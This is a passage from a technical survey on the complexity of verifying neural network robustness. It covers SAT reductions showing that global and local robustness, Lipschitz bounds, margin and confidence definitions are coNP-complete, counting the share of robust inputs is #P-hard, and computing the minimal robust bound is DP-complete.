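An input of 1 gives the variable the value 1 and its negation the value 0. An input of 0.8 gives 0.6 and 0, and an input of ½ gives 0 and 0. No input can give both a variable and its negation a positive value.

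If an assignment satisfies the formula, feeding it to the network as zeros and ones makes every clause value 1, so the output is m. Now suppose that the formula is unsatisfiable, and take any input. Round it to an assignment by setting each variable to true if its input is above ½ and to false otherwise. This assignment makes all three literals of some clause false. A false literal has the value 0, so this clause contributes 0 to the output. Each of the other m − 1 clauses contributes at most 1, so the output is at most m − 1.

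N is never negative, and it is 0 at the centre point (½, …, ½), where every literal has the value 0. The largest difference between two outputs is therefore m if the formula is satisfiable and at most m − 1 if it is not. Wurm sets δ = m − ½ and ε = ∞, so that any two inputs count as close. N is then globally robust exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable.

Wurm's later paper has a more compact version with two hidden layers. It merges the clamp with the literal values, so the variable gets 2·ReLU(a − ½) − 2·ReLU(a − 1) directly. Apart from the inputs, this network has 4n + 2m + 1 neurons. The paper also states the rounding argument more generally: the output at any point is at most the number of clauses the rounded assignment satisfies.

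### Eight clauses on three variables

A clause over three variables a, b and c can negate them in eight ways. The formula containing all eight clauses is unsatisfiable, because every assignment makes exactly one of them false. For example, setting all variables to false makes only the clause without negations false. The compact network for this formula has 29 neurons. The table gives the clause values at three inputs, with ¬ for "not" and ∨ for "or".

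| Clause | (0, 0, 0) | (0.9, 0.6, 0.2) | (½, ½, ½) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a ∨ b ∨ c | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a ∨ b ∨ ¬c | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| a ∨ ¬b ∨ c | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| a ∨ ¬b ∨ ¬c | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ¬a ∨ b ∨ c | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| ¬a ∨ b ∨ ¬c | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| ¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ c | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ ¬c | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Output N | 7 | 5.4 | 0 |

In the middle column, a has the value 0.8, b has 0.2 and ¬c has 0.6, while the other three literals have 0. The input rounds to the assignment in which a and b are true and c is false. This assignment violates only the clause ¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ c, which has the value 0.

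The output of this network never exceeds 7. Since m = 8, the threshold is δ = 7.5, and the network is globally robust. Without the first clause, the formula has seven clauses, and "all false" satisfies them all. The output at (0, 0, 0) is still 7, but the threshold is now 6.5. The outputs at (0, 0, 0) and (½, ½, ½) differ by 7, so the network is not robust. The largest difference is the same in both cases, so dropping the clause changes the answer only by lowering the threshold.

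### A finite ε, and the local question

The proof works for every ε above ½, not only for ε = ∞. If the formula is satisfiable, the violating pair consists of a satisfying assignment and the centre point. Each coordinate of the assignment is 0 or 1, so the two points are exactly ½ apart in the L∞ distance. If the formula is unsatisfiable, no two inputs at any distance have outputs that differ by more than m − 1. If inputs at distance exactly ε count as close, ε = ½ works too. Both points of the violating pair lie in the cube [0, 1]ⁿ, so the result also holds when this cube is the domain.

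For ε below ½, the construction only needs a change of scale. The network first replaces each input coordinate xᵢ with ½ + (xᵢ − ½)/(2ε). This maps ½ − ε to 0 and ½ + ε to 1, so the violating pair is only ε apart in the original input. A tiny ε therefore doesn't make the worst case easier, although the network needs larger weights.

The same network can be used to prove that local robustness is coNP-hard. Let the reference input x₀ be the centre of the cube [0, 1]ⁿ, with ε = ½ and δ = m − ½. The L∞ ball around x₀ is then the whole cube. Since N(x₀) = 0, the network is locally robust at x₀ exactly when its output is at most m − ½ on the cube, which holds exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. If local robustness is defined by labels, we add a second output with the constant value m − ½. This output has the higher score at x₀, and some input in the cube changes the label exactly when the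 formula is satisfiable.

Wurm obtains the local result through the chain of reductions instead, and uses the centre point directly only for Lipschitz robustness. Unlike the chain, the direct argument shows that on these networks the local question at the centre and the global question always have the same answer. An attacker gains nothing from being able to vary both inputs, because N has its minimum at the centre and one input of a violating pair can always be that point. The only difficulty is finding the other input, which amounts to finding a satisfying assignment. The hardness proof therefore does not explain why global queries are harder for solvers than local ones.

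### A network that is zero unless the formula is satisfiable

In the networks so far, the two cases differ only by the step from m − 1 to m. One more clamp removes everything below that step:

q(x) = Ψ(N(x) − (m − 1)).

If the formula is unsatisfiable, N(x) − (m − 1) is never positive, so q is 0 everywhere. If it is satisfiable, N reaches m at a satisfying assignment, where q takes its maximum value of 1. In both cases q is 0 at the centre point, so the argument for local robustness also works for q, now with any 0 ≤ δ < 1. For δ ≥ 1, the same argument works after multiplying q by a constant larger than δ.

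Wurm's later paper uses ReLU(N(x) − (m − 1)), which is the same function, since N never exceeds m. This function makes several other hardness proofs very short. The formula is unsatisfiable exactly when the network q is equivalent to one that always returns 0, so network equivalence is coNP-hard. For the same reason, it is coNP-hard to decide whether a network's output is independent of its secret inputs, even if all the inputs are secret.

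For the formula with eight clauses, q is zero everywhere. For the one with seven, q is 1 at (0, 0, 0) and falls along the diagonal, reaching 0 by (1/6, 1/6, 1/6). In general, q can be positive only where N exceeds m − 1. Since no clause contributes more than 1, every clause must have a positive value at such an input, so rounding the input gives an assignment that satisfies the whole formula.

Random testing is nearly useless against such a network. A random point of the cube rounds to each of the 2ⁿ assignments with equal probability. If only one assignment satisfies the formula, the probability that a random test hits a point where q is positive is at most 2⁻ⁿ. With 30 variables, that is less than one in a billion per test, even though the output at the satisfying assignment differs from the output at the centre by 1.

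## Which definitions of global robustness stay coNP-complete

A counterexample to output stability has a short certificate because, for given activation patterns, linear conditions can express both that the inputs are close and that the outputs are too far apart. Researchers have proposed several other definitions of global robustness, mostly because output stability doesn't show whether a classifier's labels can change. A definition stays in coNP if a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether a violation exists for given activation patterns. Most of the proposed definitions meet this condition, and small variations on the network q, which is zero everywhere unless a formula is satisfiable, show that they are also coNP-hard.

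### Output stability

Output stability, which limits the change in every output to δ, is coNP-complete and suits networks whose outputs are quantities, such as a steering angle. It suits classifiers less well because, as Izza and Marques-Silva point out in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, two nearly equal lists of scores can still have different labels. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024) reject the definition for classifiers on similar grounds in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*. Conversely, a perturbation that raises every score by 100 violates stability but leaves the label unchanged.

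Stability does preserve an input's label when the predicted class has a large enough margin, which is its score minus the highest score of any other class. If no score changes by more than δ, the difference between two scores changes by at most 2δ, so a margin above 2δ is enough.

### A bound on the Lipschitz constant

A network is L-Lipschitz if

∀x ∀x′: ‖N(x) − N(x′)‖∞ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖∞.

The smallest such L is the network's Lipschitz constant, which is 4 for the example network ReLU(4x − 2). The formula contains no ε, and Wurm notes that restricting it to inputs within ε of each other leaves this constant unchanged, since a path between two distant inputs can be divided into steps no longer than ε.

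An L-Lipschitz network is output-stable with δ = Lε for every ε. However, a network can be output-stable with a small δ and still have a large Lipschitz constant. For example, a network whose output rises from 0 to 0.1 with slope 1,000 and is constant elsewhere is output-stable with δ = 0.1 for every ε, but its Lipschitz constant is 1,000.

Lipschitz bounds are mainly used to certify robustness with little computation. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) compute in advance a bound on how fast the difference between each pair of scores can change. For any later input, they check, without running a solver, whether the winning score leads every other score by more than the corresponding bound times ε. If it does, no perturbation of size ε can change the label.

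Membership in coNP needs only one extra variable r. For given activation patterns, a violating pair exists exactly when the constraints

−r ≤ xᵢ − x′ᵢ ≤ r for every i, and N(x)ⱼ − N(x′)ⱼ > L · r

have a solution for some output j, and these constraints are linear. A lemma that Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, prove for networks with one output gives a certificate with a single pattern. The Lipschitz constant is the largest size of the gradient on any full-dimensional linear region. For L∞ distance, the size of the gradient is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. For Euclidean distance it is the gradient's ordinary length, whose square is also easy to compute exactly, so that version is in coNP too.

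Wurm's hardness proof for Lipschitz bounds has a gap. It reuses the network N that adds up the values of m clauses, with the Lipschitz bound L = 2m − 1. A satisfying assignment is at distance ½ from the centre and has output m, so the slope is 2m. For an unsatisfiable formula, the output is at most m − 1. Wurm claims that N is linear between the centre and the boundary of the cube, and concludes that the slope is at most 2(m − 1). But N is not always linear there, because a clause value stops growing once its literals add up to 1, and a clause with three true literals reaches that point a third of the way to the boundary.

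The unsatisfiable formula with all eight clauses on three variables is a counterexample. Raising every input from ½ to ⅔ gives each variable the value ⅓ and each negation the value 0. The clause without negations then has the value 1, the three clauses with one negation have ⅔ each, the three with two negations have ⅓ each, and the clause with three negations has 0. The output rises from 0 to 4 over a distance of 1/6, a slope of 24. The limit for m = 8 is 15, so the reduction would classify the formula as satisfiable. The same example also invalidates the proof for the local Lipschitz property at the centre.

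Using the network q repairs both proofs. If the formula is unsatisfiable, q is constant, so its Lipschitz constant is 0. If the formula is satisfiable, q rises from 0 at the centre to 1 at distance ½, so its Lipschitz constant is at least 2. Deciding whether a network is 1-Lipschitz is therefore coNP-hard.

Earlier papers had proved hardness without Wurm's argument. Virmaux and Scaman (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that the Euclidean Lipschitz constant is hard to compute for networks with one hidden layer, by a reduction from minimising a concave quadratic function on a hypercube. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, showed that even approximating the L∞ constant is hard.

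Froese and colleagues cover L∞ distance with a single hidden layer. They start from the problem of deciding whether a graph whose vertices have k colours contains k mutually connected vertices, one of each colour. Their network has T = k + k(k − 1)/2 components, one for each colour and one for each pair of colours, and all of them can be positive at once only if such a set of vertices exists. An additional input shifts all the other inputs together, so the slopes of the positive components add up. The Lipschitz constant is at least 8T² if the set exists and at most 8T² − 8 if it doesn't.

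### The same label for every nearby pair

The most direct way to make label robustness global is to require

∀x ∈ D ∀x′ ∈ D: ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ ε ⇒ class(x) = class(x′).

On a connected domain, only a constant classifier can be robust at every input, because any other classifier has a boundary between two labels, and inputs close to it have neighbours with a different label. Izza and Marques-Silva prove this for real-valued inputs and any ε > 0. The same holds on a grid of discrete values if ε is at least the grid spacing, because the label must change between some pair of neighbouring points. If ε is smaller, no input has any neighbours, so every classifier is robust.

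Wurm points out an exception for classifiers with ties. Suppose two scores are equal for inputs from −½ to ½, the first is higher to the right of this strip, and the second is higher to the left. If either label counts as correct in a tie, every interval of radius ½ has a label that is correct throughout. Wurm gives the radius as 1, but the interval from −1 to 1 extends past both ends of the strip, so neither label is correct throughout it. Training is unlikely to produce wide regions of exact ties.

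Deciding the property is still coNP-complete. It is in coNP because two activation patterns and two different labels certify a violation. To show hardness, take a classifier with scores ½ and q(x). Its label is constant exactly when q never exceeds ½, that is, when the formula is unsatisfiable.

For a trained classifier, though, finding a counterexample is easy. Given two images with different labels, the image halfway between them has a different label from at least one of them, so testing it yields a pair with different labels at half the distance. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, four halvings produce a counterexample for ε = 0.1. Izza and Marques-Silva used a general solver instead, and for two of their five networks it found no counterexample at ε = 0.1 within an hour.

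They also conclude that a network can't count as locally robust, since every non-constant classifier has inputs at which local robustness fails. This is a fair objection to generalising from a few tested inputs to the whole network, but it doesn't make the verdicts on individual inputs wrong. In their example, the boundary between two labels is at about 0.6946, and the classifier is locally robust at 0.7 for ε = 0.005.

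Some authors avoid the problem by requiring local robustness only at the points of a finite data set. This version is also coNP-complete, because a certificate can include the data point at which robustness fails. However, this version gives no guarantee for inputs outside the data set.

### Margins

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen require robustness only where the classifier has a clear preference. Let C(x) be the margin of a chosen class at x. The classifier is δ-globally robust for that class if

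∀x ∀x′: ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ ε and C(x) ≥ δ ⇒ C(x′) > 0.

Inputs near a class boundary have small margins, so they no longer rule out every useful classifier. If the network is L-Lipschitz, a perturbation changes the margin by at most 2Lε, so the property holds for every δ above 2Lε. The smallest δ for which it holds is the minimal globally robust bound.

The property is in coNP because all its conditions are linear once the activation patterns are fixed. C(x) ≥ δ means that the chosen class scores at least δ higher than every other class at x, and C(x′) ≤ 0 means that some other class, specified in the certificate, scores at least as high as the chosen class at x′. The certificate also works for other perturbations, such as a change in brightness, which adds the same unknown number to every pixel, or a translation, which moves the image by a whole number of pixels that can be included in the certificate.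 The conditions are also linear in the targeted version of the property, which forbids only changes to one particular class.

Restricting the domain to meaningful images would not change the complexity class if a description of them were available. Linear constraints describing the images would go into the linear program. If another ReLU network generated the images, the certificate would include that network's activation patterns.

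To prove coNP-hardness, give the classifier two inputs s and t in addition to x, all between 0 and 1. It has two classes, the second with constant score 0 and the first with score, and therefore margin,

g(x, s, t) = δ · (1 − 2s − min(q(x), Ψ(t/ε))),

where Ψ limits its argument to the range from 0 to 1 and ε is below ½. A ReLU network can compute the minimum as min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b).

If the formula is unsatisfiable, q is always 0 and the margin is δ(1 − 2s). The margin reaches δ only at s = 0, and a perturbation from there can raise s to at most ε. The margin after the perturbation is therefore at least δ(1 − 2ε), which is positive, so the classifier is robust for the first class.

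Now suppose some assignment x* satisfies the formula, so q(x*) = 1. At (x*, 0, 0) the margin is δ, because Ψ(0) = 0. Raising s and t to ε makes the minimum equal to 1, and the margin falls to −2εδ. This changes the label, so the classifier is not robust. With δ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the margin can fall from 1 to 0.8 in the unsatisfiable case and to −0.2 in the satisfiable one.

If the formula has a satisfying assignment, an attacker can use it by changing only the input t. The input s ensures that the classifier outputs both labels whether or not the formula is satisfiable. The hardness therefore doesn't come from recognising constant classifiers, which Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen exclude by assumption.

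A margin guarantee holds trivially if δ is larger than any margin the network produces, because it then applies to no inputs. Multiplying all scores by 10 multiplies every margin by 10 but leaves every label unchanged, so a threshold of 2 can be strict for one network and meaningless for another with the same labels.

### Softmax confidence

Athavale and colleagues measured confidence with softmax in their 2024 definition. Softmax turns scores z₁, …, zₙ into positive numbers that add up to 1:

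softmax(z)ᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(zₙ)).

The confidence is the largest of these numbers. The definition requires that every input with confidence above κ have the same label as all inputs within ε of it.

With two classes, confidence exceeds κ exactly when the winning margin exceeds ln(κ/(1 − κ)), which is about 1.10 for κ = 0.75. This threshold is usually irrational, but the property is in coNP if the user specifies the threshold as a rational margin.

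The classifier from the margin proof also shows hardness here. For κ = 0.75 and ε = 0.1, δ = 2 is enough. If the formula is unsatisfiable, inputs of the first class have confidence above κ only when s is below about 0.23. A perturbation then leaves s below 0.33, so the label stays the same. The same holds for the second class by symmetry. If the formula is satisfiable, a perturbation can lower the margin from 2, where the confidence is 0.88, to −0.4, which changes the label.

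With three or more classes, the margin no longer determines the confidence. For example, let a classifier with ten classes have a margin of ln 3. If the other nine scores are equal, the confidence is 0.25. If one of them is far above the remaining eight, the confidence is close to 0.75. The exact condition for class i to have confidence above κ is

Σⱼ≠ᵢ e^(zⱼ − zᵢ) < (1 − κ)/κ,

and no finite set of linear inequalities is equivalent to it. For given activation patterns, the check becomes a convex optimisation problem with exponentials. Algorithms can solve such problems to any desired precision, but membership in coNP requires an exact answer, so the argument from linear programming doesn't apply. Hardness does carry over, because additional classes with very low constant scores barely affect the confidence.

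Athavale and colleagues replace softmax with a piecewise linear approximation. They first replace the logarithm of the sum of exponentials with the largest competing score, corrected by at most ln(n − 1). This leaves the one-variable sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which they approximate with 35 line segments. The resulting property is in coNP.

The approximation can understate the confidence by up to

(n − 2)/(√(n − 1) + 1)²

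plus twice the error of the line segments. The main term is 0 for two classes, about 0.17 for three and 0.5 for ten. To guarantee the original property at κ, a verifier must prove the approximate one at κ minus this error. For ten classes, that lowers every threshold below ½, while the soundness theorem covers only inputs with an approximate confidence above ½. The margin definition avoids this loss.

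In 2026, Athavale and colleagues proposed a symmetric variant, in which two nearby inputs must have the same label only if both have confidence above κ. They argue that a change to a low-confidence label can be harmless if a person reviews such cases. Their example is a classifier with scores x and 0. Its label changes at x = 0, and its confidence reaches 0.75 at about −1.10 and 1.10. For κ = 0.75 and ε = 1.5, the classifier violates the original definition because a perturbation can move x from 1.1 to −0.4, which changes the label. It satisfies the symmetric definition because confident inputs with different labels are at least 2.19 apart.

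The symmetric definition is weaker but no easier to decide in the worst case. After doubling the minimum in the expression for g, the attacker can lower the margin from δ to −δ by flipping the switch t if the Boolean formula is satisfiable, so the classifier is equally confident before and after. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the margin is still δ(1 − 2s), and confident inputs of different classes stay far apart.

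### Classifiers that may abstain

*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) allows a classifier to return ⊥, meaning that it declines to answer. Its definition of global robustness requires any two inputs within ε of each other to receive the same label, unless at least one receives ⊥. The symmetric confidence definition is the special case in which the classifier returns ⊥ whenever its confidence is κ or less.

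If ⊥ is another output of a given ReLU network, deciding this property is coNP-complete. The certificate contains two labels other than ⊥, and the hardness proof for the symmetric definition also works here.

Leino and colleagues avoid the decision problem by constructing classifiers that have the property. Let K₁, …, Kₙ be upper bounds on the Lipschitz constants of the individual scores, and let j be the class with the highest score at x. They give ⊥ the score

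max over i ≠ j of zᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)ε.

If zⱼ is higher than this, no other class can overtake j within distance ε. Using ε/2 instead of ε in the construction gives global robustness for ε. If two inputs within ε of each other both receive a label, their midpoint is within ε/2 of each and must have the same label as each, so the two labels are equal. For the classifier with scores x and 0, the construction abstains between −ε/2 and ε/2, which is the narrowest gap that separates the labels by ε.

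Exact Lipschitz constants are hard to compute, but the construction needs only upper bounds. Multiplying the norms of a network's layers gives such bounds quickly. Loose bounds don't invalidate the guarantee, but they make the classifier abstain more often. Because a classifier that always abstains is also globally robust, Leino and colleagues train the network to avoid ⊥ on its training data, which favours small Lipschitz bounds. They also prove that if local Lipschitz constants certify some finite set of points, there is another classifier that certifies the same points with its global constant, but they don't prove that training will find it.

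The guarantee fails if a supposed upper bound is too low. Tobler and colleagues repeatedly halved the weights in one layer of a digit classifier and doubled those in the next, which barely affects the true Lipschitz constants. Leino and colleagues' implementation then computed constants that were far too small. It reported 98.42% of 10,000 test images as correctly classified and robust, but Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples for 8,682 of the images it certified. They also showed that power iteration, the usual method for estimating layer norms, does not guarantee an upper bound.

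### Euclidean distance

All the definitions can use Euclidean (L2) distance instead of L∞. The condition ‖x − x′‖₂ ≤ ε is then quadratic. Wurm observes that the linear-programming proof of membership fails in this case, and suggests that the problems move from the level of NP to that of ∃ℝ, the existential theory of the reals. This class contains the problems that reduce to asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. It includes NP and is probably larger.

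With Euclidean input distance, global and local robustness stay in coNP when the output conditions are linear, as they are for labels, margins and L∞ differences between outputs. For given activation patterns, one can minimise ‖x − x′‖₂² over all pairs that violate the output condition and compare the minimum with ε². This is a convex quadratic program, solvable exactly in polynomial time. Strict output conditions need another step only if the minimum is exactly ε². All the closest pairs then have the same difference x − x′, so a linear program can check whether one of them meets the strict condition.

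Global output stability with δ = ½ is coNP-hard for every Lp distance. The network min(q(x), Ψ(t/ε)) is 0 everywhere if the formula is unsatisfiable. Otherwise, at a satisfying assignment, its output rises from 0 to 1 as t goes from 0 to ε. Only t changes, so the two inputs are ε apart in every Lp distance. For local robustness, Wurm gives a separate reduction from L∞ to the other distances.

Wurm's concern is stronger when Euclidean distance also measures changes in the outputs. A violation then requires a convex quadratic function of the inputs to be large, and maximising one is not a convex problem. If the inputs still use L∞ distance and a bounded domain, the maximum is at a corner of a polytope, and the corner's coordinates are short enough to serve as a certificate. This argument fails when both inputs and outputs use Euclidean distance, although Wurm's paper does not show that the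 problem is harder than coNP.

Some perturbations give linear constraints only in the local question. For example, rescaling an image multiplies every pixel by an unknown factor. When the image is fixed, as in the local question, each new pixel value is a linear function of that factor. In the global question the pixels are unknown too, so the constraints contain products of unknowns.

### The share of robust inputs

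A designer may accept a few vulnerable inputs and ask what share of the domain is locally robust. Answering this requires measuring how much of the domain the counterexamples occupy, so finding one is not enough. The task resembles the problems in #P, which ask how many short proofs a "yes" answer to an NP question has. The standard example is counting the assignments that satisfy a formula. Toda proved in 1991 that a machine able to solve such counting problems in one step could decide every problem in the polynomial hierarchy in polynomial time.

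Computing the share of robust inputs is #P-hard. The proof uses a modified version q′ of the network q, in which almost every input acts as a truth assignment. For a large number k, each variable in q′ has the value Ψ(k(xᵢ − ½)) and its negation has the value Ψ(k(½ − xᵢ)). Both values are exactly 0 or 1 unless xᵢ is within 1/k of ½. With ε = 1/k, the classifier has the scores ½ and min(q′(x), Ψ(t/ε)), where x is in [0, 1]ⁿ and t is between 0 and ε.

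If x rounds to a satisfying assignment, changing t flips the label, so none of these inputs is robust. If x rounds to any other assignment, the label stays the same under every allowed perturbation. The exceptions are inputs with some coordinate within 2/k of ½, and their share is at most 4n/k. With k = n · 2ⁿ⁺⁴, this bound is a quarter of 2⁻ⁿ, the share of the cube that belongs to one assignment. Multiplying the share of non-robust inputs by 2ⁿ and rounding to the nearest integer therefore gives the number of satisfying assignments. Although k is huge, it has only about n + log₂ n + 4 binary digits.

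A yes/no version, such as "are at least 99% of inputs robust?", is still hard, because a binary search over the percentage could find the number of satisfying assignments in polynomially many steps. Wurm leaves open whether sets defined by ReLU networks have structure that makes their volume easier to calculate or approximate.

Sampling gives a rough answer with less computation. About 18,500 random inputs are enough to estimate the share to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, however many dimensions the domain has, though each input still needs a local robustness check. Sampling also can't distinguish a share of zero from one in a billion, which matters if an attacker chooses the inputs. Izza and Marques-Silva add that a guarantee based on samples from an estimated distribution of real inputs is only as reliable as that estimated distribution.

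### The definitions compared

| Requirement | Complexity | Use or limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs differ by at most δ | coNP-complete | Suits numerical outputs; says little about labels |
| Lipschitz constant at most L, L∞ distance | coNP-complete, even with one hidden layer | Covers every ε; upper bounds allow fast certification |
| Same label for all nearby pairs | coNP-complete | Apart from ties, only constant classifiers pass on connected domains |
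| Local robustness at each point of a finite data set | coNP-complete | No guarantee for other inputs |
| Same label if one margin is at least δ | coNP-complete | Suits classifiers; δ depends on the scale of the scores |
| Same label if one or both softmax confidences exceed κ, two classes | coNP-complete with a rational margin as threshold | Equivalent to a margin condition |
| The same with three or more classes | coNP-hard; linear programs don't prove membership | Solvers need an approximation |
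| No two nearby inputs with different labels unless one gets ⊥ | coNP-complete for a given network | Holds by construction if the Lipschitz bounds are valid |
| L2 distance between inputs, linear output conditions | coNP-complete | Needs quadratic instead of linear programs |
| Share of inputs that are locally robust | #P-hard | Sampling estimates it but misses rare failures |

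## The cost of computing the minimal globally robust bound

A margin guarantee is false if its threshold δ is too low, and it covers few or no inputs if δ is too high. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen therefore compute the minimal globally robust bound, the smallest δ for which the guarantee holds, instead of asking the user for a threshold.

Computing the minimal globally robust bound is harder than checking a single δ, but by less than the alternating quantifiers in its definition suggest. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen describe the running time of their method as exponential in the number of ReLUs and do not assign the problem to a complexity class. The classification below is derived here from standard results about optimisation problems, mostly from the 1980s.

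### How the alternation arises

Let C(x) be the margin of the chosen class at x, and let G(δ) stand for the margin property with threshold δ:

∀x ∀x′: ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ ε and C(x) ≥ δ ⇒ C(x′) > 0.

For a given δ, deciding G(δ) is coNP-complete. Now suppose a user wants to know whether the minimal bound is at most some number θ. Written out, the question is

∃δ ≤ θ ∀x ∀x′: …,

which has the form of a Σ₂P problem. If the formula also has to express that δ is minimal, it needs the condition that every smaller δ′ fails, which means that for every δ′ < δ there exist two inputs that violate G(δ′). The whole statement then has the pattern ∃∀∃, which belongs to the third level of the polynomial hierarchy.

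The number of alternations in a formula gives only an upper limit on the difficulty of the problem. An equivalent formula may have fewer.

### Why it disappears

Raising δ can only shrink the set of inputs that the guarantee covers. A classifier that has the property at δ = 2 therefore also has it at δ = 3. If any threshold up to θ works, θ itself works, so

∃δ ≤ θ: G(δ) is equivalent to G(θ).

The existential quantifier can be removed because θ is always at least as good as any smaller value, so the question is in coNP. This argument doesn't apply to the backdoor problem, where the existential quantifier ranges over patches and no patch is always at least as good as the others.

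The condition that no smaller δ works also simplifies. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen assume that numbers come in steps of Δ, the computer's precision. A threshold δ is then minimal exactly when G(δ) holds and G(δ − Δ) fails. Checking δ − Δ is enough because if G fails there, it fails at every smaller threshold.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen say their problem is challenging because checking even a single δ requires reasoning about a very large space of unknown inputs, and finding the minimum requires checking many values of δ. Monotonicity makes the second difficulty much less serious, because each check can halve the interval that contains the bound. If the bound lies between 0 and 10, 24 checks locate it to within a millionth.

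### The most confident vulnerable input

Instead of looking for the smallest safe threshold, one can look for the input with the largest margin that a perturbation can still push out of the class. Let

δ* = max C(x) over all pairs x, x′ with ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ ε and C(x′) ≤ 0.

The classifier has the property G(δ) exactly when δ is greater than δ*. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen call this maximisation the dual problem, although it is not a dual in the sense of linear programming. They chose it because the solvers they use cannot handle a constraint that must hold for every value in a continuous range, whereas the dual problem only requires finding one pair of inputs. If no input can leave the class, they set δ* to 0.

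As an example, take a classifier on [0, 1] with two classes whose scores are ReLU(4x − 2) − 1 and 0, and let ε = 0.1. The margin of the first class is

C(x) = ReLU(4x − 2) − 1,

which is at most 0 for x ≤ 0.75. A perturbation can therefore push every input up to 0.85 out of the class. The margin never falls as x rises, so the maximum is at x = 0.85, where C(x) = 0.4. The neighbour x′ = 0.75 has a margin of exactly 0, and the definition counts such a tie as a failure.

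The thresholds that work are all the numbers above 0.4. For example, δ = 0.44 covers the inputs from 0.86 upwards, and a perturbation can take them no lower than 0.76, where the margin is still 0.04. The threshold 0.4 itself fails because of the input 0.85, so there is no smallest threshold that works. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen therefore define the minimal bound as δ* + Δ, where Δ is about 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ near 0.4 in the usual 64-bit number format. Covering only inputs with a margin strictly above δ would also solve this, because δ* itself would then be the smallest threshold that works.

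The dual always has a maximum on a bounded domain. Fixing the activation patterns and the competing class at x′ makes the dual a linear program. There are finitely many such programs, and δ* is the largest of their maxima.

If a perturbation can turn any input into any other, δ* equals the largest margin the class reaches, and the guarantee covers no inputs. In the example, the largest margin is 1, at x = 1. A perturbation size of 0.25 is enough for the guarantee to cover no inputs, because it can move x = 1 to 0.75.

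Each class has its own bound, so a classifier with ten classes has ten bounds. The targeted version of the property has a bound for each ordered pair of classes, or 90 for ten classes. Except for differences due to ties, the ordinary bound of a class is the largest of its nine targeted bounds. A tool can therefore split the work into separate searches, whose number is polynomial in the number of classes.

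Athavale and colleagues propose a symmetric definition, in which only inputs classified with high confidence must agree. It leads to a similar maximisation. With margins as the measure of confidence, the critical threshold is the largest r for which two nearby inputs with different labels both have a margin of at least r. This adds one variable and two linear constraints to each linear program. In the example, the worst pair is 0.8 and 0.7, and both inputs have a margin of 0.2, so the symmetric threshold is half of δ*.

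### Is the bound above or below a given number?

Deciding whether δ* ≥ θ is in NP, because the certificate for a violation of the margin property at δ = θ proves a "yes" answer. Deciding whether δ* ≤ θ is in coNP, because the same kind of certificate, with C(x) > θ instead of C(x) ≥ θ, proves a "no" answer.

Both questions are also complete for their classes. The hardness proof for the margin definition used, up to a constant factor, the margin

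1 − 2s − min(q(x), Ψ(t/ε)),

where q is the network that is zero everywhere unless a formula is satisfiable, and Ψ limits its argument to the range from 0 to 1. If the formula is satisfiable, an input with margin 1 can leave the class, so δ* = 1. If it is unsatisfiable, the margin is 1 − 2s. It reaches 0 at s = ½, so the most confident vulnerable inputs have s = ½ − ε and margin 2ε. Deciding whether δ* is at least 1 therefore decides satisfiability, and deciding whether δ* is at most 2ε decides unsatisfiability.

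The gap between the two cases also makes δ* hard to estimate even roughly. With ε = 0.001, δ* is either 1 or 0.002. An algorithm that returned a number between δ* and 100·δ* would return at least 1 in the satisfiable case and at most 0.2 in the unsatisfiable one, so it would decide satisfiability. A smaller ε gives a larger gap, so no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate within any fixed factor of δ* unless P = NP.

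Two inputs are enough to confirm a lower bound on δ*, but an upper bound must hold for all pairs of inputs. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's solver improves both bounds at the same time, so a user can stop it at any point and still have an interval that contains δ*.

### Is the bound exactly a given number?

The statement "δ* = θ" combines an NP condition, δ* ≥ θ, with a coNP condition, δ* ≤ θ. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis introduced the class DP for such combinations in *The complexity of facets (and some facets of complexity)* (1984). DP contains the problems whose "yes" instances are exactly those that satisfy one NP condition and one coNP condition.

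*The Polynomial Hierarchy*, a chapter of Papadimitriou's textbook *Computational Complexity*, warns against confusing DP with NP ∩ coNP. A problem in NP ∩ coNP has short proofs for both "yes" and "no" answers. DP contains all of NP and all of coNP, and its hardest problems probably have short proofs for neither answer. Allender, Loui and Regan, in *Other Complexity Classes and Measures*, give the example of deciding whether the shortest tour through a set of cities has length exactly k. A tour of length k shows that the shortest tour is no longer than k, but doesn't rule out a shorter one.

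The standard DP-complete problem is SAT-UNSAT, the problem of deciding, for two formulas φ and ψ, whether φ is satisfiable and ψ is not. It is DP-complete because one can translate the NP condition of any DP problem into φ and the negation of its coNP condition into ψ.

To reduce SAT-UNSAT to the question about δ*, build the networks q_φ and q_ψ for the two formulas and give the chosen class the margin

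C(x, y, t) = 1 + max(q_φ(x), 2·q_ψ(y)) − 3·Ψ(t/ε).

All inputs are between 0 and 1, and ε is at most 1. The second class has the constant score 0.

The maximum in this formula is never above 2. If t = 0, raising t to ε subtracts 3 from the margin, which leaves at most 0. Every input with t = 0 is therefore vulnerable, and since the margin is largest at t = 0, δ* is simply the largest margin that the classifier produces:

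| φ | ψ | δ* |
|---|---|---|
| unsatisfiable | unsatisfiable | 1 |
| satisfiable | unsatisfiable | 2 |
| unsatisfiable | satisfiable | 3 |
| satisfiable | satisfiable | 3 |

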